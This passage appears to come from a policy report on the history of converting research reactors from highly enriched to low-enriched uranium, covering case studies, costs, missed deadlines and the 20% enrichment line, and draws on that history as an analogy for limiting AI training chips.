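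The same problem would be worse in computing. Supercomputers are retired so soon that an office counting machines "converted or shut down" could report near-total success within a decade or so without having changed anything. To measure its effect, the office would have to count what laboratories bought next.

The programme also counts a reactor as converted once its operator has loaded a single LEU assembly. Its first American case, the University of Michigan's Ford reactor, was counted in 1981 but took three years to convert fully and kept its spent HEU on site until October 1987. Taken literally, the definition would already include BR2, which held three LEU test assemblies in 2023, though SCK CEN does not regard it as converted. The department says its 111 successes include all major producers of molybdenum-99. This must refer to the uranium targets that producers irradiate to make the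 isotope, since BR2 still uses HEU fuel.

Counting reactors gives a small teaching reactor the same weight as a large one. In 2016 the National Academies found that seven reactors used 80% of the HEU that civilian research reactors consumed each year, about 410 kilograms out of 510. Six of the seven are in the United States and western Europe, and none of those six has converted. A count of converted computing centres could mislead in the same way if the few largest kept their accelerators, so counting computing capacity would be better than counting sites.

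### Uranium removed

By March 2021 the NNSA had removed or diluted 6,811 kilograms of HEU, its officials told Pomper and colleagues. About 1,634 kilograms was of American origin, 2,282 was of Russian origin, and the other 2,895 was "gap" material, which neither country's return programme covered. The IAEA's figure of almost 3,500 kilograms is close to what the two return programmes had moved by the end of 2014, so it probably excludes the gap material. Thirty-three countries and Taiwan had no HEU left by 2021. This year the NNSA announced the removal of all enriched uranium from Venezuela, whose only research reactor had already shut down.

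These amounts are much larger than the 25 kilograms that might make a bomb, but they are small compared with the remaining civilian stocks, which came to slightly more than 60 tonnes worldwide in the National Academies' report. The work has also slowed. The return programmes moved more than 1,500 kilograms in fiscal year 2013, while the Department of Energy's goal for fiscal year 2027 is 15 kilograms.

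### What persuaded operators to convert

The first pressure to convert came from American control of the supply. For most operators outside the Soviet bloc, the only practical source of HEU was the United States, which had to license each shipment. In the late 1970s the Carter administration avoided new commitments and required the president's approval for any supply of more than 15 kilograms. Operators who could not count on the next licence had good reason to look into LEU. Von Hippel reports that by 1995, 20 of the 38 foreign reactors of one megawatt or more that used American HEU were at some stage of conversion.

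In 2004, the operators of thirteen other foreign reactors with American HEU had no plans to convert them. All were low-power reactors whose first core lasts for the life of the reactor, so their operators would never need another shipment. We would expect this if control of supply was a major reason other operators converted. But American policy was also not to pay for converting foreign reactors of this kind, so some of the thirteen operators may have lacked the money. Still, they were in much the same position as a laboratory that already owns its accelerators.

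A second supplier weakens this kind of control. By 2004 Russia had begun to sell HEU to the last few western European reactors that used it, without asking them to convert. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the United States also continues to supply both HEU and LEU to research reactors at home and abroad through the NNSA.

In 1992 Congress wrote the pressure into law. The Schumer amendment, named after Charles Schumer, then a member of the House of Representatives, lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license an export of HEU for a research reactor only if:

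1. no less-enriched fuel or target exists that the reactor can use;
2. the recipient has promised to switch as soon as it can use one;
3. the US government is actively developing one for that reactor.

The promise made conversion a condition of supply, where before American officials had only hoped for it. The clause about active development also bound Washington, because if the government abandoned work on the new fuel, it could no longer legally export HEU to the reactors waiting for that fuel. Operators who wanted to keep using HEU in the meantime therefore had a reason to want the research to continue.

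It is hard to tell how much the amendment itself achieved. Annual exports had already fallen from nearly 700 kilograms in 1978 to about 160 by 1990. They reached zero in 1995 and 1996, but by then many of the larger customers were converting anyway. The law probably did more to keep exports from rising again than to bring them down. In 2005 Congress loosened it for makers of medical isotopes.

Spent fuel gave the United States another way to influence operators. By the mid-1990s many research reactors had filled their storage space or were close to it, according to *IAEA Cooperation with RERTR and Spent Fuel Return Programmes* by Adelfang, Goldman and colleagues. The United States had once taken back the fuel it supplied, but it let that policy lapse for HEU in 1988. In 1996, as part of its effort to encourage conversion, it offered to take fuel back again. The offer covered about 5.2 tonnes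 of HEU in 33 countries. Operators who accepted got rid of an expensive liability, but those who missed the closing date, eventually May 2019, might have to keep their fuel.

The National Academies report that all the reactors in the scheme had converted or planned to do so before it ended. This is weak evidence that the scheme caused this, because the offer would have appealed most to operators who were already willing. Take-up was also slow. In 2004 the department's inspector general expected only about half of the 5.2 tonnes to come back by 2009, and the total had reached about 1.6 tonnes by 2021. Von Hippel expected France to reprocess much of the rest, or Canada to bury it. A similar offer would probably work less well for chips, because spent fuel is a burden to its owner while a used accelerator has resale value. A government that wanted old accelerators back would probably have to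 buy them.

The strongest evidence is for the effect of funding. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required its licensees to convert their reactors if the government paid. By 2004 eleven American university reactors had converted. Eight others could have used an existing fuel but had not converted, because the Department of Energy had not provided the funds. Nearly all of these eight were under the same rule, so funding seems to have made the difference. Budgets then grew, and Oregon State University, the University of Wisconsin and the NRAD reactor in Idaho all converted in 2008 or 2009.

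Those eight reactors are also the best evidence of what would have happened without a programme. Suitable fuel was available, but none of their operators had paid to switch to it. If operators elsewhere were similar, few of the conversions on record would have happened anyway. This is the opposite of the conclusion about closures. But all eight were small American reactors whose cores lasted so long that they had no pressing need for new fuel of any kind.

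Abroad, the IAEA often acted as buyer and go-between. Adelfang and colleagues explain that it invited bids for the Portuguese reactor's new fuel, had independent experts judge them and signed a three-way contract with the operator and the French manufacturer CERCA. The fuel arrived in early 2007, and the reactor had fully converted by September. Chile wanted to make its own fuel, so from 2001 the IAEA helped the Chilean manufacturer qualify it through tests in the Netherlands, and the operators loaded a full core in 2006. For Poland's MARIA reactor, the plan was to buy two test assemblies and order the rest only if they performed well.

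Some of this help went beyond fuel. The IAEA helped Libya choose and buy a new control system, and American money paid for upgrades and training in Vietnam so that people would use the reactor more after it converted. If operators got better equipment along with the new fuel, a steady number of publications afterwards does not prove that the fuel change alone did no harm to scientific output.

Between 2010 and 2016, national leaders also made pledges at a series of Nuclear Security Summits. Pomper and colleagues credit the summits with clearing Ukraine of HEU in 2012, after the United States had pressed for it for nearly two decades. Of the 33 HEU-free countries, 15 became so after the summits began. The summits' effect on conversions is less clear. Operators converted only six reactors from 2010 to 2014, compared with 18 from 2004 to 2008, because most of the easy cases were already done.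 At the last summit, 22 countries promised to convert or close all their civilian HEU reactors as soon as this was economically and technically feasible. Belgium, France, Germany and Pakistan did not sign, and Russia did not attend, so of the countries with the most difficult reactors, only the United States made the promise.

### What it cost

Budget figures for conversion are easy to misread because every line also funds other work. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* gives $496 million for the parent office in fiscal year 2024, but more than half was for disposing of plutonium. The narrower line, "Reactor Conversion and Uranium Supply", came to $166.7 million that year and $143.2 million the next, but it also pays for diluting surplus HEU and recovering scrap uranium to fuel new types of power reactor.

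For fiscal year 2026 the department asked for $63.4 million, about $80 million less than the year before, and attributed the cut to ending its work on converting the six high-performance reactors in the United States. That work had apparently accounted for more than half of the budget line. Congress instead provided $143.2 million, and the department plans to spend the extra money on the high-performance reactors through fiscal year 2027.

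Ordinary conversions cost far less than the work on high-performance reactors. Converting the eleven American university reactors cost between $0.4 million and $1.6 million each, or less than $18 million in total. Without adjusting for inflation, that is under three months of recent spending on the high-performance reactors. The difference is mainly the cost of developing a new fuel. Moving old fuel can cost more than replacing it. In 2007 the United States paid $35 million to transport spent fuel containing 80 kilograms of HEU from the Czech Republic to Russia.

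The price of the new fuel is still unknown, and operators will have to keep buying it for as long as their reactors run. In 2016 the National Academies found no credible estimate. The American manufacturer BWXT had given a rough one that assumed 88 to 90% of the new assemblies would pass inspection, the same as for HEU fuel. The committee thought this too optimistic because the manufacturing process is so different.

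### Target dates

In 2004 von Hippel thought that nearly all the remaining reactors above one megawatt could be converted by about 2012 if the denser fuels succeeded. The programme aimed to convert every reactor on its list by 2013, but it repeatedly postponed that date.

| Year of the plan | Reactors on the list | Target for finishing | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Not reported | 2013 | Missed: 88 converted or closed, as reported in 2014 |
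| 2005–06 | 105–106 | 2014 | Missed: about 90 by 2015 |
| 2007–09 | 129 | 2018 | Missed: more than 80 reactors still on HEU in 2021 |
| 2010–11 | 200 | 2020 | Missed: just over 100 converted or closed by 2021 |
| 2012 | 200 | 2025 | Missed: 111 by September 2025 |
| 2013 | 200 | 2030 | Not yet due |
| 2014 | 200 | 2035 | Not yet due |

Between 2004 and 2014 the target date slipped by 22 years, partly because officials added reactors to the list. Those additions can't explain the later delays, because the list stayed at 200 reactors from 2011 to 2014 while the target went from 2020 to 2035.

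The National Academies committee blamed much of the delay on how the programme had developed its uranium-molybdenum fuel. Before the tests failed, managers had expected a version to be on the market around the end of 2006. They then turned to the foil without involving manufacturers enough. The experts who reviewed the fuel work had close ties to the programme, and nobody carried out an independent technical review of the manufacturing. The committee still thought the main threats to the 2035 date were political, such as the breakdown of cooperation with Russia.

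Small reactors could also take a long time to convert. China built a series of 30-kilowatt reactors, each with about one kilogram of HEU, and sold five of them abroad. In 2006 the IAEA started a joint project on converting them, and by 2008 the participants had agreed that conversion was feasible with no loss of safety or performance. The reactors in Ghana and Nigeria were converted only after the last summit in 2016, and those in Pakistan, Iran and Syria were still using HEU in 2021, for political reasons.

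The department's total has risen by 21 since 2015, or about two a year, and the department planned to add one in fiscal year 2026. To finish a list of 200 by the end of 2035, it would have to add almost nine a year. At about two a year, the work would last into the 2060s.

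## Case studies: operators and governments that kept highly enriched fuel

The average of two reactors a year covers very different situations. Some operators are waiting for a fuel that is still being developed. Others could have switched years ago, but they or their governments decided against it. Nearly all of them say they need HEU, and laboratories asked to give up AI accelerators would probably say much the same about chips. The histories of these reactors help show when such a claim is true.

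### FRM II in Germany

The Technical University of Munich has run FRM II, a 20-megawatt reactor at Garching, since 2005. It supplies neutrons to physicists and chemists, and doctors have used its fast neutrons to destroy tumours near the skin. Its fuel is 93% enriched, although the American conversion programme was well under way when the university planned the reactor. Eight years before FRM II started up, Argonne proposed an alternative design that used low-enriched uranium. The Clinton administration also pressed Germany to change the plans, without success.

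The Bavarian state government set conditions for conversion that few reactors could have met. Pomper and colleagues report that it would accept conversion only if performance fell by less than 5% and the structure of the core did not change. Oregon State's reactor, whose conversion still counts as a success, would have failed the performance condition because it lost about 30% of its slow neutrons.

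The new reactor opened even though the United States declined to supply HEU for it. According to Physics Today's *DOE plans bomb-grade uranium fuel for Idaho reactor* (2023), the operators first used American uranium left over from an abandoned German reactor project and later turned to Russia, which did not ask them to convert.

German authorities also applied some pressure. According to MLZ, a research partnership based at the reactor, the 2003 operating licence required a switch to fuel enriched to no more than 50%, which would still have been HEU. The German government promised the change by 2010, then moved the date to 2018, and the university missed that date as well. In 2019 the Greens in the Bavarian parliament petitioned the state's environment ministry to stop the reactor until it complied. The courts sided with the university. FRM II's *Confirmed in last instance* (2025) announced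 that the Federal Administrative Court had found the reactor was operating legally. The university may keep using its present fuel until conversion is complete.

The operators explain in FRM II's *Fakten zur Bedeutung und Forschung der Umrüstung* that they missed the deadline because no suitable denser fuel had qualified in time. They add that none had qualified by 2024 either, and that no comparable reactor had yet converted. All of this is true, but they were partly responsible for the problem, since Argonne had offered its design while Bavaria could still have built a different reactor. Once the compact core existed, replacing its HEU required a fuel that nobody had.

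Bavaria now supports conversion to LEU. In April 2023 its science ministry approved a plan to finish by 2030, although the minister, Markus Blume, said in FRM II's *Politik unterstützt Umrüstung auf niedrig angereichertes Uran* that he still wanted the same performance as before. MLZ's *Important fuel test for FRM II successful* reported in December 2025 that two plates of the new monolithic fuel had passed an irradiation test. In November 2026 Framatome announced the first two full-size plates, made of depleted uranium. A test of an LEU assembly is planned for 2028. World Nuclear News reports that Bavaria is paying for most of this work through the university, with help from European projects, including one worth €12.8 million.

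The 2030 date looks unrealistic because irradiation, cooling and licensing would normally take two to five years after the 2028 test begins. Conversion in the early to mid-2030s seems more likely, if the test goes well.

By January 2026, FRM II had been out of operation for almost six years, since the pandemic, and had no firm restart date, according to *Sorgenkind in Garching* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa. Six years without neutrons is as large a loss as a 10% cut in flux over 60 years. If output mattered most, keeping the reactor running deserved at least as much attention as the last few per cent of its performance.

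### The American high-performance reactors

Six high-performance research reactors in the United States are waiting for a new fuel:

- The Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, which runs at 250 megawatts. Most of its work is classified testing for the Navy's reactors.
- The critical assembly that belongs to the Advanced Test Reactor.
- The High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge, the country's strongest reactor source of neutrons for research and one of the two producers of californium-252.
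- The University of Missouri Research Reactor, which mainly makes medical isotopes, including lutetium-177 for treating tumours.
- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology reactor, a six-megawatt machine for testing materials and advanced fuels.
- The Neutron Beam Split-core Reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency in Maryland. Researchers there publish more than 300 papers a year.

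The National Academies also included TREAT, an Idaho reactor that was shut down at the time but due to restart on HEU. It needs an entirely different kind of low-enriched fuel.

Uranium density is the obstacle for most of these reactors. With low-enriched silicide fuel, a core of the same shape would hold only about half the uranium it needs. Oak Ridge has nevertheless chosen silicide for its conversion, but the fuel must pass more tests because the design includes boron and the reactor would run the fuel beyond the conditions it is qualified for.

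General Electric's small test reactor in California was one of eight American reactors still using HEU in 2016, although it could have converted with an existing fuel. The obstacle was a legal dispute between the company and the Department of Energy. The National Academies found that for years the conversion office could not even pay the operators to discuss a plan.

Scientists at NIST expect conversion to reduce their neutron flux by about 10%. To compensate, the conversion programme is helping to pay for a new cold source, a vessel of liquid deuterium that slows neutrons to the low energies many scattering experiments need. Making better use of the neutrons is probably cheaper than developing a fuel with no flux loss. A programme converting supercomputers could make similar trades, such as paying to improve a laboratory's software when it accepts slower chips.

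The operators of these reactors have been under much less pressure than their counterparts abroad. The 1986 conversion rule applies only to reactors licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and only once a suitable fuel exists. The Idaho and Oak Ridge reactors belong to the Department of Energy, which also controls the uranium. Supplies are also in no danger of running out. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the government still had 20 tonnes of HEU set aside for civilian research reactors in 2016, enough to supply every such reactor in the world for about 39 years at the rate of consumption then.

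The National Academies suggested a way to reduce the danger sooner. By their rough estimate, all but one of the high-performance reactors in the United States and Europe could probably run on existing silicide fuel enriched to 45% or less. Only European operators had made calculations that supported this. The committee wanted American operators to investigate it as an interim step. Five years later, the American plans that Pomper and colleagues describe still went straight from weapons-grade uranium to LEU.

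Under those plans, the MIT reactor's fuel would qualify in 2024, the reactor would convert a few years later, and the others would follow by 2035. That date now looks doubtful, because the department has already tried once to end the work and Congress's extra money will fund it only through fiscal year 2027. By the time they convert, the reactors will be about 65 years old on average, and most will need new licences. The National Academies thought it reasonable to compare the cost of converting them with the cost of building new ones designed for LEU, but nobody was planning any replacements.

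### Russia's domestic reactors

Russia has more HEU-fuelled research facilities than any other country. In 2016, the National Academies counted 32 operating HEU research reactors in Russia, over 40% of the world total. Pomper and colleagues counted 43 in 2021, more than half of the total. Russia started up only one new HEU reactor between the two counts, so most of the apparent increase must come from different definitions.

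Soviet officials saw no reason to convert reactors at home. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, so the uranium in its own laboratories could not help it become a nuclear power. The National Academies partly accept this reasoning, saying that, apart from the risk of theft, converting a reactor does more good in a country without nuclear weapons. Russian officials also trust their guards and fences, and prefer to protect the material where it is. A government whose companies already train frontier AI might reason the same way about the chips in its own laboratories.

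Theft is still a serious concern because about half of the 32 reactors were critical or similar assemblies, which hold large stocks of lightly irradiated fuel.

In 2010 Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, agreed with the US Department of Energy to study converting six Russian reactors. Pomper and colleagues write that the studies found conversion feasible for all six. One of them, Argus, at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, was converted. The National Academies say that conversion was feasible for some of the remaining five, but as of 2021 there were no plans to convert any of them.

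Operators objected on technical grounds, believing that conversion would make their reactors less efficient and limit the experiments they could do. Pomper and colleagues reply that most converted reactors elsewhere had not lost flux, which is right on average but doesn't show that a very powerful reactor would keep its flux. They also cite a 2008 article reporting that some Russian institutes saw having an HEU reactor as a matter of prestige, even if it was shut down. Keeping one left open a return to nuclear research and could bring in more money for staff and security, so institutes had reasons to hold on to the uranium even if nobody needed the neutrons.

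Some of the technical objections are sound. The National Academies identified six Russian reactors and critical assemblies that could not be converted with any fuel available then or soon afterwards. One was SM-3 at Dimitrovgrad, which makes californium-252. Two others there, both RBT reactors, could physically run on LEU, but they burn partly used fuel from SM-3 and so cannot convert until SM-3 does. Another of the six is PIK, near St Petersburg, which Russia started up in 2021. The committee judged that most of the remaining reactors could convert without losing performance if the government made conversion a priority and paid for the fuel.

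American money had helped overcome that lack of interest, but it stopped in the mid-2010s as relations between the United States and Russia broke down. Rosatom would no longer accept American funds for work outside its own priorities, and the Department of Energy cut off most contact between its laboratories and Russian scientists. A Russian expert interviewed by Pomper and colleagues blamed the American side for the break. The war in Ukraine has made a revival even less likely.

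Russia has also kept exporting HEU. Besides the fuel for FRM II, Rosatom agreed in 2013 to supply a new French reactor and delivered fuel for a Chinese fast reactor in 2019. Dmitry Kovchegin, a Russian nuclear security specialist, thinks that, apart from foreign pressure, only the desire to save money has a real chance of reducing HEU use at home. The Kurchatov Institute now controls most of the country's HEU-fueled research reactors, and it may decide it does not need so many.

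### Producers of medical isotopes

Companies make molybdenum-99 by irradiating uranium targets and dissolving them to extract the isotope. In the mid-2000s the four big producers, in Canada, the Netherlands, Belgium and South Africa, all used HEU targets. They had resisted changing to LEU because of the cost and the risk of interrupting production. A low-enriched target contains less uranium-235, so unless a producer can redesign the target, it has to process more uranium and generate more waste to make the same amount of isotope.

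The Schumer amendment allowed exports of American HEU for targets, as for fuel, only if the recipient promised to convert. From about 2003 the Canadian isotope producer MDS Nordion lobbied Congress to remove this condition, and its supporters warned that American hospitals might run short of isotopes. In 2005 Congress passed the Burr amendment, which let producers in Canada and four European countries import American HEU for isotopes without committing to convert.

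The warning about shortages was weak, because the Schumer amendment still allowed exports to producers that had no usable alternative yet. The United States also relied heavily on a single foreign reactor, which threatened its supply more than an export law did. But it is understandable that members of Congress gave way, since they were weighing an uncertain risk of nuclear terrorism against the chance that heart patients would go without scans.

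One useful provision of the amendment ordered a study of whether producers could manage with LEU and required the government to suspend the exports if American needs could be met without them. In 2012 Congress passed the American Medical Isotopes Production Act, which aimed to end the use of HEU in isotope production worldwide by 2020. Pomper and colleagues report that producers largely met that goal. South Africa's producer has used only LEU targets since August 2017. In December 2021, after years of helping producers convert, the Department of Energy announced that it had approved the last shipment of HEU to Europe for isotope production.

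Isotope producers that had called conversion too costly managed it within about a decade, once the US government offered help and set an end date. The United States had unusual influence over them because it supplied the uranium and was the largest buyer of the isotope. Producers could also convert their targets before the reactors converted their fuel. BR2, for example, irradiated low-enriched targets while still running on HEU fuel. Technetium-99m works equally well in hospitals whichever uranium it came from, whereas converting a reactor's fuel can weaken the beams that physicists use.

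### The Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment

Even the Department of Energy plans to run a new civilian reactor on weapons-grade uranium, the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment at Idaho National Laboratory. Its private partners have included the utility Southern Company and the reactor developer TerraPower. Uranium dissolved in hot liquid salt will serve as both fuel and coolant. The reactor will use fast neutrons, which split uranium-235 much less readily than slow ones, so its fuel needs more of that isotope than the fuel in an ordinary power station.

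As proposed in 2023, the reactor would produce only 200 kilowatts of heat and run for six months, but it would need 648 kilograms of 93% enriched uranium. That is more than the world's civilian research reactors use in a year, according to the National Academies. The department was to pay $90 million of the estimated $113 million cost.

The department's main objection to low-enriched fuel was the size of the core it would require. In a Reuters report published by Lincoln Daily News, *US urged not to use bomb-grade uranium in nuclear power experiment*, the department said that a low-enriched core would be about three times as tall and wide and would need 40 times as much fuel salt, which would raise construction costs and create more radioactive waste. It also told Physics Today that a small core was needed to reproduce the behaviour of the planned commercial reactor. The uranium was already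 at the Idaho laboratory and would never leave it, and the experiment would be short.

In May 2023 twenty specialists, including three former members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, asked the department to stop work until it had an LEU design. Their letter, published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center as *Proposed MCRE Reactor Violates U.S. Nonproliferation Policy of HEU Minimization* (2023), called the use of HEU "a convenience rather than a necessity". They had a good argument, since TerraPower's commercial version would use LEU. The signatories accepted that an LEU experiment would probably cost more overall, even after savings on security, but pointed out that the United States had told every other country to bear such costs.

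Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas, one of the signatories, also wanted someone to verify the claim that LEU would require 40 times as much salt. The department's figures are at least consistent with each other, because a core 3.4 times as large in each dimension has about 40 times the volume. They support the claim that LEU would be inconvenient but do not show that it would be impossible.

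American policy allows HEU in a new civilian reactor only if it "supports vital U.S. national purposes", as quoted in Scientific American's *U.S. Plan to Put Weapons-Grade Uranium in a Civilian Reactor Is Dangerous*. The U.S. Department of Energy could decide for itself whether its own Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment met that condition. It issued the *Final Environmental Assessment for the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment (MCRE) Project* in August 2023, and the project went ahead.

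The project has since sped up. *Idaho lab produces first-ever fuel for fast molten salt reactor experiment* (Spangler, 2025) reported that the laboratory had made its first production batch of fuel salt in September 2025 and expected to operate the reactor as soon as 2030. *US DOE funding to accelerate molten salt reactor development* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the department had approved funding for an accelerated final stage and the partners were aiming for a first chain reaction in 2027. The reactor needs 72 to 75 batches of about 18 kilograms each, or roughly 1.3 tonnes of salt. The department estimates that an LEU version would need about 50 tonnes, so the laboratory is evidently still making fuel for the HEU design.

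### Need, cost, prestige and weak pressure

We can more easily judge an operator's claim to need HEU by asking what would have happened if someone else had paid for conversion and no HEU had been for sale.

| Case | Could LEU have done the job? | What the holdout wanted to keep | Who could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRM II | Yes, in a different reactor, but not in the one Bavaria built | Flux and an unchanged core | The United States, until Russia sold the fuel; German licensing authorities |
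| American high-performance reactors | Not with the fuels qualified so far | Flux and a full programme of experiments | The US government, which owns four of the six |
| Russia's reactors | In most cases | Funding, prestige and freedom to experiment | The Russian government |
| Isotope producers | Yes, with new targets and processing | Low costs and steady production | The United States, as supplier and largest customer |
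| Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment | Yes, in a much larger reactor | A small, cheap experiment with less waste | The department running it, and Congress |

Only the American high-performance reactors and a few in Russia had no workable alternative to highly enriched fuel for most of the period. For the others, LEU meant a larger machine, a higher bill or a change in routine. Operators have an incentive to describe all of these as technical obstacles, because a technical obstacle excuses them from converting, while people may ask whether they should accept an expense or inconvenience. Letting the operator alone decide which kind of obstacle it faces would be a mistake.

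Prestige is harder to measure as a motive, because an institute that enjoys the status of an HEU reactor may also have a use for it. In Russia, the evidence for prestige comes from interviews and one older article. The clearest sign of it is that an owner keeps a reactor after the experiments have stopped.

Alternative suppliers helped some operators keep using HEU. The operators of France's High Flux Reactor in Grenoble agreed in 1998 to convert it, but France had by then begun to receive HEU from Russia, and Pomper and colleagues report that the conversion work was suspended. FRM II also got HEU from Russia after the United States refused to supply it. Isotope producers, whose supplier was also their biggest customer, did convert. The problem would be worse for chips if countries outside an agreement made good accelerators.

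The most capable reactors have converted last or not at all, partly because a high-performance reactor is by definition one that the earlier fuels could not serve. These reactors also use most of the HEU, do science that is hard to do elsewhere and often belong to the government in charge of the policy. Some reactors with very little scientific output, such as the idle ones in Russia, have not converted either, so late conversion does not prove that a reactor is scientifically important. The largest supercomputers would probably be in a similar position to the most capable reactors. El Capitan, for instance, belongs to an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and the officials enforcing a cap would find it hard to refuse the laboratory's request for chips.

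FRM II also shows how much the timing of a decision matters, because choosing LEU before construction would have required a different design, while converting the finished reactor has required decades of fuel development. Laboratories replace supercomputers every few years, so a chip policy would often have the chance to influence a machine before it was built, but only if its conditions applied when the laboratory wrote the specification.

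It is harder to establish whether an exemption at home weakens demands abroad. Critics of the Idaho reactor expect other governments to reject a double standard, and some evidence supports them. After the Burr amendment, negotiators shelved work on international guidelines for HEU. South Africa, which refused American requests to give up its stock, has argued that countries should reduce military as well as civilian uranium. But in the 1980s, the State Department thought that converting American reactors would be only a "marginal" inducement to foreign operators.

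The United States has so far kept pressing foreign operators to convert. In May 2023, the month of the experts' letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withheld part of a Belgian request for HEU on the grounds that BR2 could convert by 2026 (Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project, 2023). Belgium continued its conversion. The Idaho exemption is not yet known to have stopped any conversion, but the Idaho reactor has not started up and foreign operators may cite the exemption later. The exemption has already made the American position harder to defend, because the United States refused Belgium some of the uranium it requested for a reactor that makes a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, while the department set aside more than twenty times BR2's annual supply for a six-month experiment.

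## Calculations: whether chips have an equivalent of the 20 per cent line

American officials withheld weapons-grade uranium from Belgium because they regarded fuel enriched to just under 20% as a safe replacement. The conversion programme depends on that judgement. A programme for computers would need a similar line between chips that laboratories could buy freely and chips they could not. For uranium, physicists can calculate how much harder it becomes to make a bomb as enrichment falls. A rougher calculation shows how long a training run would take on chips that are bad at training.

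### Why the limit is 20%

Critical mass is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction. In weapons-grade uranium, a neutron released by one fission has a good chance of splitting another uranium-235 nucleus before it escapes. At lower enrichment, it mostly meets uranium-238, which slows or absorbs neutrons and seldom splits. A larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so extra mass can make up for lower enrichment. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, calculated the critical mass of a bare metal sphere.

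| Enrichment | Critical mass of a bare sphere (kg) | Multiple of the 93% figure |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 53 | 1 |
| 70% | 87 | 1.6 |
| 45% | 185 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 367 | 6.9 |
| 19.75% | 782 | 14.7 |
| 15% | 1,351 | 25 |
| 10% | Very large | Very large |

The only sharp boundary is at about 6% enrichment, below which no amount of uranium metal can sustain the fast chain reaction that a bomb needs.

Brown and Glaser trace the 20% figure to a compromise in a 1954 memorandum (*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*). President Eisenhower had offered to share civilian nuclear technology, and his National Security Council wanted the exported fuel to be "of less than weapons grade", which had no official definition. Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed one. On advice from Los Alamos, he treated uranium enriched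 to 10% or less as safe in any quantity. Between 10% and 20%, he would allow exports only if the receiving country's total holdings stayed below a limit, which fell as enrichment rose. He was willing to go as high as 20% because reactors using such fuel would need only 20 to 25% more uranium-235 than American reactors using weapons-grade fuel.

The limit on quantity soon failed. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very small reactors, and thought 100 kilograms of uranium-235 might supply as many as fifty of them. Several countries instead bought five-megawatt reactors that held 20 to 30 kilograms of 20% uranium, so the first load of fuel used up most of a country's allowance. The switch to exporting weapons-grade uranium in 1958 made the allowance meaningless, and American officials did not restore it when they returned to the 20% line in 1978.

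The plutonium argument later gave the 20% line better support. Glaser modelled a 30-megawatt reactor at many enrichments, confirmed that just under 20% was a sensible choice, and cast doubt on using fuel enriched to 20 to 50% in new reactors.

The IAEA treats uranium enriched to less than 20% as material that cannot go into a bomb without further enrichment. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the amount of uranium-235 that its inspectors aim not to miss is 25 kilograms above that line and 75 kilograms below it. The ratio is similar for Glaser's spheres, which contain about 50 kilograms of uranium-235 at 93% enrichment and 154 kilograms at 19.75%. Moore stresses that the inspection figures are not critical masses. They determine how often inspectors must visit, so lowering them would cost an underfunded agency money it doesn't have. Governments therefore have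 a reason to keep a threshold that sets inspectors' workload, even if the science changes.

### The dispute over uranium just below the line

In June 2024 Kemp, Lyman and three colleagues argued in *Science* that the 20% line is too high, estimating that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon. They were concerned about high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which they defined as uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. One research reactor holds too little HALEU for a bomb, and regulators had thought it implausible that thieves would rob several reactors at once. But the US government is now paying to develop more than ten power reactor designs whose cores would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms. Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* gives planned enrichments of 18.5% on average for TerraPower's Natrium reactor and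 19.75% for Oklo's Aurora.

Kemp and colleagues wanted power-reactor fuel kept below 10 to 12% enrichment, or else large stocks of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) guarded as closely as HEU. Under present rules, HALEU never gets the highest level of protection, however much is in one place. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* cites American laboratory reports that describe using HALEU directly in weapons as impractical but not impossible.

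The 12% estimate is open to challenge because it comes from a simple formula for explosive yield. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, object that physicists derived the formula for much more enriched material, in which the chain reaction runs far faster. They show that it would also predict a large explosion from 6% uranium, a sign that it may be unreliable at low enrichments. This weakens the case for 12% in particular but does not show that 19.75% is safe, and they accept that a firm answer would need classified information.

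Both sides cite J. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos who testified to Congress in 1984. Kemp and colleagues report that he confirmed uranium was usable in weapons down to 10% enrichment. Cosgrove and Read quote more of the testimony, in which Mark called such a weapon possible "on paper" but with "quite tremendous" penalties. He was also willing to consider fuel enriched to 50% for research reactors. His testimony therefore does little to support any exact line.

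The industry's main reply came from the American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body. It argued that research reactors had used this fuel for over 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, that turning reactor fuel into a weapon would be very hard, and that any new limit should come from international agreement through the IAEA. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel answered in January 2025 that the safeguards had developed around small quantities. They seem right, because a good record at sites with tens of kilograms is weak evidence about sites with several tonnes.

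The critics have a better argument about cost. Kemp and colleagues wrote that many designs could go ahead under a lower limit with "only modest economic consequences", citing a workshop report on very small reactors. Cosgrove and Read point out that fast reactors fuelled with uranium need enrichment above 12% to run. A lower limit would rule them out or push their designers towards plutonium, which is easier to use in a bomb.

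IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that the NNSA was about to commission a National Academies study. Jill Hruby, then the agency's head, said the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of its fuel. The 20% line is based only on enrichment.

Kemp and colleagues also note that information and software useful for designing weapons have spread around the world. More people could probably now design a weapon around a large, inefficient core. So even the uranium line depends partly on what people know how to do, although that knowledge has changed slowly enough for one limit to last seventy years.

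### The Tehran reactor

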